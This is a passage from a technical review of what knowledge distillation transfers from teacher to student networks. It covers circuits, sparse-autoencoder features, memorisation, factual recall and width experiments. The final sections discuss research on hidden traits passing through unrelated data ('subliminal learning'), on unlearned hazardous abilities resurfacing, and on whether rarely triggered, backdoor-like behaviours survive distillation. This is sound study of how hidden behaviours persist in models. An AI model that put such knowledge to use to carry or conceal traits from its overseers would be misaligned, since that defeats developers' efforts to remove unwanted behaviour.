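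The missing head for repeated items may not be a real loss either. According to Haskins and Adams' linear probes, this head mainly encodes the previous number in the sequence. Probes on single heads recovered that number with 18% accuracy from this head in GPT-2 and with 17% accuracy from the best head in DistilGPT-2, which is in layer 4. The student seems to have the same information, but later in the network.

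Other probes, applied directly to the residual stream, perfectly recovered the numbers already in the text from both models. They recovered the next number with up to 94% accuracy in GPT-2 and 78% in DistilGPT-2. The two models' residual streams are equally wide, so this drop can't be explained by the student packing features into a narrower stream.

DistilGPT-2 could continue number sequences written in digits but not those written in words, such as "four, five, six". On the word sequences, its logit difference was −1.64, meaning it was more likely to repeat the last word than to continue the sequence, while GPT-2 scored 3.81.

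### What the student inherited

DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it from every other layer of GPT-2 rather than from random weights, according to *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026). This probably explains much of what the student kept. Each layer has 12 heads in an arbitrary order, yet all three of the student's heads in the table have the same number as their counterparts in the teacher. The odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 1,700. The student's layers 2, 3 and 4 most likely began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9.

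The teacher components that the student lacks also fit this pattern. MLP 8 lies between two copied layers, and the head for repeated items is in layer 1, which the copying probably skipped. Haskins and Adams suggest that students discard this head because it isn't crucial, and they point out that DistilBERT lacks a similar head that BERT has. But BERT's head is also in layer 1, and DistilBERT also began as a copy of every other layer of its teacher. In both cases, training may never have rebuilt a head that the student didn't inherit.

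The greater reliance on single components appeared in all three pairs that Haskins and Adams tested. DistilBERT has 6 layers to BERT's 12. Minitron 4B has 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then trained on another 94 billion tokens. Both students have residual streams as wide as their teachers'. On the number task, ablating a single component lowered performance by an average of

- 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2
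- 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT
- 0.8% in Llama and 2.2% in Minitron

If ablating components one at a time caused the same total fall in performance in both models, a student with half as many components would have twice its teacher's average fall. The observed ratios are between 2.6 and 4, so there is a further effect, but it is smaller than the raw averages suggest. The effect also doesn't hold for every component. Ablating the last MLP layer lowered BERT's performance by 77% and DistilBERT's by 5%, even though the two layers' outputs were very similar.

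### One circuit that failed and one that survived

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the same two models on two other tasks. In the name-identification task, a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 texts and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student usually favours the wrong name. It may prefer the name that appears more often in the text, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this.

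In the greater-than task, a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 gave such numbers a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750 (87.7% of the teacher's figure). The key comparison happens in head 1 of layer 9 in GPT-2 and head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2, and the two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the mechanism into an earlier layer. However, the same two heads also find the next number in a sequence, and the student's head probably began as a copy of the teacher's. If so, distillation kept the head working and didn't have to rebuild it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka haven't verified the rest of the student's greater-than circuit, as they acknowledge.

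They suggest that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit into the student's depth. But the name circuit doesn't obviously need more than six layers. Its longest chain has about four steps:

1. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word.
2. Induction heads use this to detect that a name has appeared before.
3. Inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name.
4. Name movers copy the other name to the output.

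In GPT-2, the heads for these steps are spread over most of the 12 layers, so copying every other layer would have removed some of the steps. Training would then have had to rebuild them, but it may have been too short, or too few of the training texts may have needed them. Training a six-layer student for longer, or on more texts that need this skill, would help to decide between the two explanations.

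It is also unclear how much of the name circuit is left in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the early steps in student heads with the same layer and head numbers as the teacher's. Restoring these heads' correct activations after changing the names had almost no effect. But these are often the wrong heads. Haskins and Adams found that the previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2 has a nearly identical counterpart in layer 2 of DistilGPT-2, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested a student head in layer 4. Haskins and Adams also found a weak name mover in the student's last layer, which pays much less attention to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no name mover in the student. Both pairs agree that the student can't do the task, but the mechanism may be weakened rather than entirely absent.

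### Feature survival in DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also ran both models' activations through sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They correlated each dictionary entry's score in the teacher with its score in the student, then averaged the correlations over entries. They call this average feature survival.

| GPT-2 layer | DistilGPT-2 layer | Feature survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
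| 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.53 |

The later layers match much better when the comparison accounts for the student having fewer layers. The student's last layer resembles the teacher's last layer more than it resembles the teacher's layer 5, so the student goes through a similar progression in fewer layers.

A survival score of 0.53 could mean that about half the features are intact and the rest are gone, or that all of them are noisier. The measure can also understate how much survives. In the first layers, the two models' activations are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but feature survival is only 0.34. Comparing GPT-2 with a second GPT-2 trained from a different seed would show what score to expect without compression.

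The teacher's dictionary also misses any features that only the student has, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge. In the middle and last layers, its entries were only about half as active in the student as in the teacher, so some may have stayed off altogether. The test texts were 1,000 simple children's stories, in which a feature such as "legal French" would hardly ever be active, so the survival figures provide almost no evidence about such rare features.

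The student's general performance had also fallen. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 50% higher than GPT-2's on the stories and on Wikipedia text. These figures alone would not have shown that the student had mostly kept one skill and lost another.

### Small networks with and without a teacher

Unlike the comparisons above, *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) includes small networks that learned without a teacher. Kang and Kim trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using 20 ResNet-152 teachers, 20 distilled ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-18 networks without distillation. They took the 50 strongest principal components of each network's last layer before the output and grouped correlated components from different networks into shared features.

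An average image activated about 71 features in the undistilled networks, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. Most of the difference came from rare features, which the undistilled networks used more. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the undistilled networks shared 96.

Limited capacity can't easily explain why the students use fewer rare features, because undistilled networks with the same architecture do use them. The much larger teachers also use few of them. The students seem to have followed the teacher's signal, and some of the features they lack may have been quirks of individual training images.

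Kang and Kim counted a feature as active on an image if any of the 20 networks of that kind used it, so the count can exceed 50. The students' lower average could therefore mean that each student uses fewer features or that the students resemble one another more. Either would be an effect of the teacher, since the students and the undistilled networks are the same size.

Keeping only 50 components also means the study probably misses very rare features. An on/off feature that is active on one image in 1,000 has about 1/250 of the variance of an equally strong feature active on half of them, so it would seldom be among the 50 strongest components. The study therefore can't show whether the teacher's wider last layer represents more features in total. It covers fairly strong directions that are active on few images, but leaves out most of the low-variance features that the toy models predict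 a narrow student will drop.

*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) compared distilled image classifiers with networks of the same size trained from raw data. The distilled networks generally represented more visual concepts on the object being classified and fewer in the background.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison for language models whose students are both narrower and shallower than their teachers. They measured interactions between words in the input instead of directions in the activations. For two words, the interaction is

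$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the model's score for the correct answer when it sees only those words of the pair. "Green" and "hand", for instance, have a joint effect if together they suggest "beginner" and separately they don't. Distilled students had fewer strong interactions than models of the same size that had been fine-tuned on the same data without a teacher. So size doesn't explain this difference either.

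Distillation also brought the students somewhat closer to their teachers. The smallest GPT-2 shared 19.8% of the strongest tenth of its teacher's interactions before training and 24.8% after standard distillation, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of this rise may come from the training data, because the comparison doesn't include the fine-tuned model. LLaMA-7B reached a similar 24.2%, although it is about half its teacher's size and the GPT-2 student is only about a fifteenth. The model families differ in other ways, but if size were the main obstacle, the larger student would probably do better.

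### Features in distilled reasoning models

Smaller models can learn from reasoning models to write out long solutions before they answer. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, studied Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. They trained crosscoders, which give each feature one direction in each network, to compare each Qwen model before and after distillation. Because they didn't compare the Qwen models with DeepSeek-R1, their results show what distillation added to a model but not what it failed to pass on.

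Both versions shared most features. A few were specific to the distilled model, including features for doubting a previous step and for checking a result. Strengthening a self-reflection feature made the model write 970 words instead of 289 to answer which number follows 1, 2, 3. Strengthening a deduction feature shortened its solution to some equations from 842 words to 461. The 14-billion-parameter model may have gained more features of its own than the smaller models did.

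Baek and Tegmark also ablated reasoning features that were stronger in the distilled model. This lowered the distilled model's logits for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but hardly changed the original model's. The difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing features chosen for being stronger in one model should affect that model more. Their type of crosscoder can also make shared features look specific to one model, so they may have overcounted the new features. The steering experiments are better evidence that at least some of these features matter to the distilled model.

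Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found almost no new features after a different kind of distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. The student was the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Baek and Tegmark had studied, so it already had whatever reasoning features it had gained from DeepSeek-R1. Yu and colleagues trained it with three teachers:

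| Teacher | Width of residual stream (student: 1,536) | Share of the teacher's advantage gained | Features specific to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | 1,536 | 80% | 0 |
| Skywork 7B | 3,584 | 26% | 42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 3,584 | 9% | 30 |

Researchers trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. On about 3 million tokens, every feature that was active at least ten times in one version of the student was active at least once in the other. Distillation changed how often features were active by less than 20% for between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used features. The student took on none of the 42 or 30 features specific to the larger teachers.

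Training with JustRL changed how much the student used the features it already had. The feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, close to the 34% difference between the original student and the teacher.

The two larger teachers have as many layers as the student, but their residual streams are 2.3 times as wide. The crosscoder found at most 42 features that the student lacks, though the wider stream might be expected to have thousands. The count is probably too low. The crosscoder's loss includes two nearly identical versions of the student and only one teacher, so an entry for a shared feature reduces all three errors, while an entry for a teacher-only feature reduces just one. The crosscoder also explained about 76% of the variance in the larger teachers' activations, compared with 81–82% in the student's, and teacher-only features may well be part of what it missed.

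The low scores with the larger teachers don't establish that the student was too small to represent their features. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, the student's predictions changed only a tenth as much as with JustRL, too little to show how much the student could represent. JustRL was also easier to imitate, since it started as the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and was then trained further with reinforcement learning.

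Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows that a student can improve without gaining features. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, with and without a short warm-up on the teacher's solutions. With the warm-up, the student gained 46% of the teacher's advantage instead of 30%, but the researchers found no new features with their crosscoders. They then added the warm-up's changes in feature use to the activations of the student that had no warm-up. Its average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the warmed-up student's 21.9%. When they assigned the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy didn't improve. Some of the gap between this student and its teacher therefore came from how the student used its features, and closing that part of the gap took no extra width.

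### The controls a capacity claim needs

To show that a student lost a feature because it was too small, a researcher needs to compare it with a student of the teacher's size and an undistilled network of its own size. Anything the same-size student lacks must be due to the data, the objective or the training, as with the widest Pythia student in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that a distilled image classifier's predictions differed considerably from those of its teacher, which had the same architecture. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), no same-size student agreed with its teacher on every prediction.

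*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues) traced such failures to the transfer data. In one task, the teacher had learned a hard rule, and the transfer data contained a simple cue that often gave the same answer. A student of the same size never learned the hard rule if the cue was right on every example. If the cue was right on only some examples, the student learned the rule, but more slowly the more often the cue was right. A student could lose "legal French" in this way if every French contract in its transfer data contained the word *tribunal*.

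An undistilled small network shows what the architecture learns from the same data without a teacher. Suppose that a small student lacks a feature of its teacher, and that all the networks trained on the same data until they stopped improving. The two controls then point to different causes:

| Same-size student | Undistilled small network | Most likely reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | Lacks it | The student is too small |
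| Has the feature | Has it | The student used its room for something else |
| Lacks the feature | Has it | The teacher's signal or the distillation objective |
| Lacks the feature | Lacks it | The data, or training that failed to find it |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. If an undistilled network has a feature, the architecture can represent it, but perhaps not alongside everything else the student learned from its teacher. Widening the student slightly would help test this. If the feature then appeared and nothing else disappeared, the original student probably lacked the capacity for it.

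None of the comparisons described above tracks individual features and includes both controls. For DistilGPT-2, the controls would be a 12-layer student and a 6-layer network trained without a teacher. Both controls and the 6-layer student should start from random weights, so that features copied with the teacher's layers aren't mistaken for features the student learned. Testing the effect of a narrower residual stream would require another student with 12 layers and fewer than 768 dimensions.

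## Features the teacher rarely uses

A student can lack one of its teacher's rarely used features for three reasons. The student may be too small, which is the only one of the three problems that a wider student helps with. The feature may appear too rarely in the transfer data for the student to learn it. Or the feature may appear there without changing the teacher's outputs, so the student can imitate those outputs without learning the feature.

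### Features with no visible effect

When a student imitates only the teacher's output probabilities, the gradient of the loss on one token with respect to a student weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (s_i - t_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta},$$

where $z_i$ is the student's logit for token $i$. The teacher enters only through its probabilities $t_i$. Imagine two teachers that give the same probabilities on all the transfer data, though only one of them has a feature for legal French. Suppose that each trains a student, and that the two students start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. They receive the same gradients at every step and end up identical, however wide they are.

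A student might still learn the feature from ordinary next-token training on French contracts, if the loss includes a next-token term. It might also learn the feature if it is trained to match the teacher's internal activations, as in some methods, because a feature can change those activations without changing the outputs.

Most features presumably have some effect on the outputs, and the size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a teacher gives each of two possible words 50% when neither of two features is active. One feature raises the first word to 50.1%, and the other raises it to 90%. At temperature 1, a student without the first feature gets a gradient of 0.001 on each logit, and the KL divergence is 0.000002. For a student without the second, the gradient is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.37, about 180,000 times as large. A student with room for only one of these features should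 keep the second even if the first is active 100,000 times as often.

A feature can also affect outputs on inputs where it isn't the main feature. The student that Hinton and colleagues trained without any 3s recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set even before they corrected its bias. Another student, trained on just 7s and 8s, misclassified only 13.2% of a test set with all ten digits after a similar correction. The teacher's probabilities for a 7 or an 8 evidently depend on features that also distinguish the other digits.

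Some of this information is lost if a developer stores only the teacher's $K$ largest probabilities for each token. A feature that changes only the probabilities of unlikely tokens then does not affect the stored values. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that a rare correct token can fall in the discarded tail, which gives the student a poorer signal than ordinary training would.

### Counting occurrences

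The Pythia students in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* trained on about 0.49 billion tokens. If each token independently has probability $p$ of activating a feature, the feature appears about $pN$ times in $N$ tokens, and the chance that it never appears is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. The table assumes that the teacher and the student read the same mix of text.

| The feature is active once per | Occurrences in the teacher's 300 billion tokens | Occurrences in the student's 0.49 billion | Chance that the student sees none |
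|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 3,000,000 | 4,900 | about 0 |
| 10 million tokens | 30,000 | 49 | about 0 |
| 100 million tokens | 3,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 1 billion tokens | 300 | 0.49 | 61% |

The student would have to learn the feature in the second row from 49 examples, about one every 610 training steps, each in a batch with more than 16,000 other tokens. It would probably never see the feature in the last row, and has only a 9% chance of seeing it more than once. Rarity therefore matters even where it cancels out of the calculation of the toy model's best arrangement, because that calculation assumes training has already found the arrangement.

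Rare features are even easier to miss in real text because their occurrences cluster within documents. If the feature in the second row is active on 50 tokens of each document where it appears, the expected 49 occurrences amount to about one document, and the chance of missing the feature entirely rises from almost zero to 37%.

*Geometric Limits* can't show what happened to the teacher's rarest features, because it counted a dictionary entry as a feature only if it was active on more than one token in 100,000. Its probe for French was 98.9% accurate in the narrowest student and 99.4% accurate in the teacher. Its probe for legal text was 97.4% accurate in that student and 97.8% accurate in the teacher. It did not probe for legal text in French.

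### What pruned and quantized networks forget

The idea that compression mainly harms rare examples comes in large part from work on pruning. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each level of pruning and tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9% and significantly affected 170 classes. Removing 90% lowered it to 72.6% and affected 637. Storing weights as 8-bit integers affected 119 classes with one method and 144 with another. The tests used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, which weakens the evidence from the smaller counts but matters little for the 637.

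Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression damages performance on the long tail of less frequent instances. But many of the images affected by pruning were hard for other reasons. Human raters judged that 44% of them required a fine distinction between similar classes and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images in each case. Even the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of the affected images correctly. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so frequency can't explain most of the differences between classes. The difficulty with similar classes fits the prediction that a network with too little capacity merges related features. But these networks were not distilled students, and pruning removes weights without training the network to imitate a teacher.

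### Facts that students fail to learn

Students can fail to learn facts even when they have enough capacity and the facts come up often in training. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) made tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits, so no student could guess the entries. A query applies one table to four pairs, so the answer has four digits. The students knew 20 tables, and their teachers, which had the same architecture, knew five more. During on-policy distillation, the students practised on problems that used those five.

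Across four language models, the students answered 13.1% of single queries about the new tables correctly, compared with 0.03% when the teacher didn't know the tables either. An answer is correct only if all four digits are right, so 13.1% would correspond to about 60% of individual digits if errors in the four digits were independent. When the teacher's advantage was instead a new way of combining known facts, the students solved 79.1% of problems with structures they had never seen.

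Most of the problem came from the training objective. Tang and Yang had used the reverse KL, and the students learned far more of the new facts with the forward KL, the usual distillation loss. The gradients suggest why. With the reverse KL, the gradient on logit $i$ at temperature 1 is

$$s_i\left(\ln\frac{s_i}{t_i} - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t)\right),$$

which is small whenever the student gives token $i$ a very low probability. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one 0.1% while the teacher gives it 99.9%. The forward KL pushes its logit up with a gradient of about 1, and the reverse KL with a gradient of about 0.014. A student that is confidently wrong about a fact would therefore learn it slowly, even if the teacher states it on every occasion.

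The teacher's uncertainty can have a similar effect, as He and colleagues found when distillation slowed their student's learning of facts. They sorted questions by how spread out the teacher's probabilities were at the first token of the answer. By the end of ordinary pre-training, a student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. Most of the facts it still had to learn were therefore those on which the teacher gave the weakest signal. Moderate distillation from the start of training did improve factual recall, presumably because the student still had many easy facts to learn.

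He and colleagues then used distillation only on tokens where the teacher was confident, and ordinary training on the rest. The student kept about 97% of the factual recall it would have had without a teacher, along with large gains in reasoning. The remaining gap closed after standard post-training. A teacher is probably less certain of facts it has rarely seen, but uncertainty is not the same as rarity.

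### Memorised text

Memorised passages are a purer test of rare features, because whatever a network uses to recite one web page is of little use elsewhere. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They distilled this teacher into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages, and also fine-tuned a model of the student's size without a teacher. A passage counts as memorised if a model given the passage's first 50 tokens reproduces the next 50 exactly.

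The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the undistilled small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the undistilled model had not, the student memorised only 18. The student's smaller size could explain this. The student also failed to memorise 696 passages that both other models had memorised. The distillation objective is the likely cause for these passages, because the undistilled model was the same size as the student and was trained on the same text the same number of times. Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary training forces a small model to predict the exact next token even where it is uncertain, while the soft targets used in distillation let it stay uncertain. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

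The passages the student memorised stood out because they were easy to compress, with repetitive or formulaic wording. Frequency can't explain which passages it memorised, because the data contained no duplicates. A simple classifier that used only compressibility and the teacher's uncertainty separated memorised passages from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. The student memorised 706 passages, and both other models had memorised 676 of them too.

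Borkar and colleagues also removed those 706 passages from the transfer data and trained a new student with the same teacher. It memorised only four passages, all of them new, so the teacher did not pass on the removed ones through the rest of the text. In another experiment, they trained a student on text that the teacher generated when given the start of each passage. This student memorised about as much overall as the one trained on the teacher's probabilities, but it inherited 50 passages that the undistilled model had not memorised, compared with 18. Presumably, when the teacher reproduces a passage word for word, that passage becomes an ordinary training example for the student.

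### Width and knowledge in Llama students

Testing the effect of capacity itself requires changing the student's size. In *Train What You Deploy*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama 3.2 3B, whose residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, into students with residual streams of 1,024 to 3,072 dimensions. All the students kept the teacher's MLP hidden layer of 8,192 neurons and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The nine tests include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. The last column follows from the other two.

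| Residual-stream width | Nine-task average | MMLU | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 62.0 | 48.9 | 63.7 |
| 1,536 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| 2,048 | 66.4 | 56.1 | 67.7 |
| 2,560 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 68.9 |
| 3,072 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Teacher (3,072) | 66.2 | 60.6 | 66.9 |

The students' nine-task average passed the teacher's at a width of about 2,048, although the lead was within the evaluation's margin of error. At that width, their MMLU score was still more than four points behind the teacher's, and it recovered only near the full width. Without MMLU, the student with half the teacher's width about matched the teacher. The last increase in width, from 2,560 to 3,072, added over three points on MMLU and nothing on the other tests.

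We would expect this if broad knowledge depended on many rarely used features and the narrower students had no room for them. Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because widening the residual stream also enlarges other parts of the network. They trained one student at each width and ran no comparisons without full training of the MLP layers.

The starting weights also complicate the comparison between widths. Chen and colleagues initialise each student by compressing the teacher's weights, but the widest student, at 3,072 dimensions, needs no compression. It could have inherited the teacher's knowledge with little need to relearn it. A fairer test of width would start every student from random weights, though 10 billion tokens would then be far too few. MMLU also doesn't measure how rare a feature is, so tracking known rare facts at each width would be more informative.

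### Abilities the teacher doesn't display

The clearest evidence about features with no visible effect comes from unlearning, or training a model to stop using an ability. Unlearned abilities often return after a little further training, so the model evidently keeps much of what it needs for them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether a student would inherit these hidden abilities.

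In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same, and trained a randomly initialised student to imitate it too. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had nearly identical outputs but differed in what they had retained, because they started from different weights. The result was similar in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

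In practice, nobody has a perfect English-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods and distilled each result into a randomly initialized student of the same architecture. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained without the data to be unlearned. Students did better when the unlearning had worked well. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The method whose students did worst left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%.

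Korean made up half of the original training text, which also served as the transfer data, and the student was the same size as its teacher, so the ability the teacher had lost was neither rare nor too large for the student. The teacher's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean, so matching them did little to teach the student Korean, as the gradient argument predicts. Slow relearning is only indirect evidence about features, though, and Lee and colleagues did not look for Korean features inside the students.

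They also tried starting points between the teacher's weights and random ones. They shrank the unlearned model's weights, added noise and then repaired the damage by distillation. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but also made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the model matched one retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B with questions about dangerous biology and hacking. Resistance improved, but general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this loss to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. If they are right, the loss of useful knowledge has the same cause as the missing features in the occurrence table.

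### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that look unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the student sometimes picked up the teacher's favourite animal, although the data never mentioned one. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

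They also proved that, if student and teacher share an initialisation, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. A simplified version with squared error shows why. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the two networks' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the dot product of this step with $\Delta$ is

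$$\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The step never points away from the teacher, and it is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$, that is, if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. Subliminal learning is consistent with the gradient argument because the numbers depend very slightly on the teacher's trait. It shows that a feature can affect outputs even on data unrelated to it.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied an extreme case in a small image network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three extra outputs received no training. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% by guessing.

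As Chauhan and Shah moved the two starting points apart, the student's accuracy fell smoothly to chance. It also collapsed if the teacher moved too far from the shared start. With a high learning rate, the teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student recognised only 10.4%. The three outputs carried nearly as much information about the digits as before, so the student could no longer use it.

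The effect is less reliable in larger models. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models with LoRA, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix, and varied its size (rank). A Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the test prompt lacked the system message used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

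One study concludes that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That may be right for the language models it tested, but Chauhan and Shah trained all of their student's weights, and it still inherited the teacher's ability. Their student was also trained to match the teacher's exact outputs, while the language models were trained only on sampled numbers, which might explain the difference.

A narrower student can't share its teacher's full set of starting weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to the usual case of a large teacher and a small student. Students that inherit a compressed version of the teacher's weights, or some of its layers as DistilGPT-2 did, are harder to judge. They may keep an unseen trait because training never removes it, even without a hidden signal.

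### Behaviours that rarely appear

A behaviour that only an unusual input triggers is an extreme case of a rarely used feature. The trigger may never appear in the transfer data, and the teacher's outputs on other inputs may show no sign of the behaviour. None of these studies planted such a trigger in a large teacher and tested whether a small student inherited the behaviour. The closest equivalent is reciting a memorised passage when given its first 50 tokens. In Borkar and colleagues' study, the students recited only a few of the passages their teacher had memorised, even though the transfer data contained the triggers. They recited more when they trained on text the teacher had written.

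A developer can't assume that distillation will remove a behaviour, whether unwanted or useful, just because it is rare. A hidden ability may remain in a student that starts from the teacher's weights but be missing from a randomly initialised student of the same size. Predicting whether a student will keep a feature requires knowing how strongly the feature affects the teacher's outputs, how often it does so in the transfer data, and where the student's starting weights came from.
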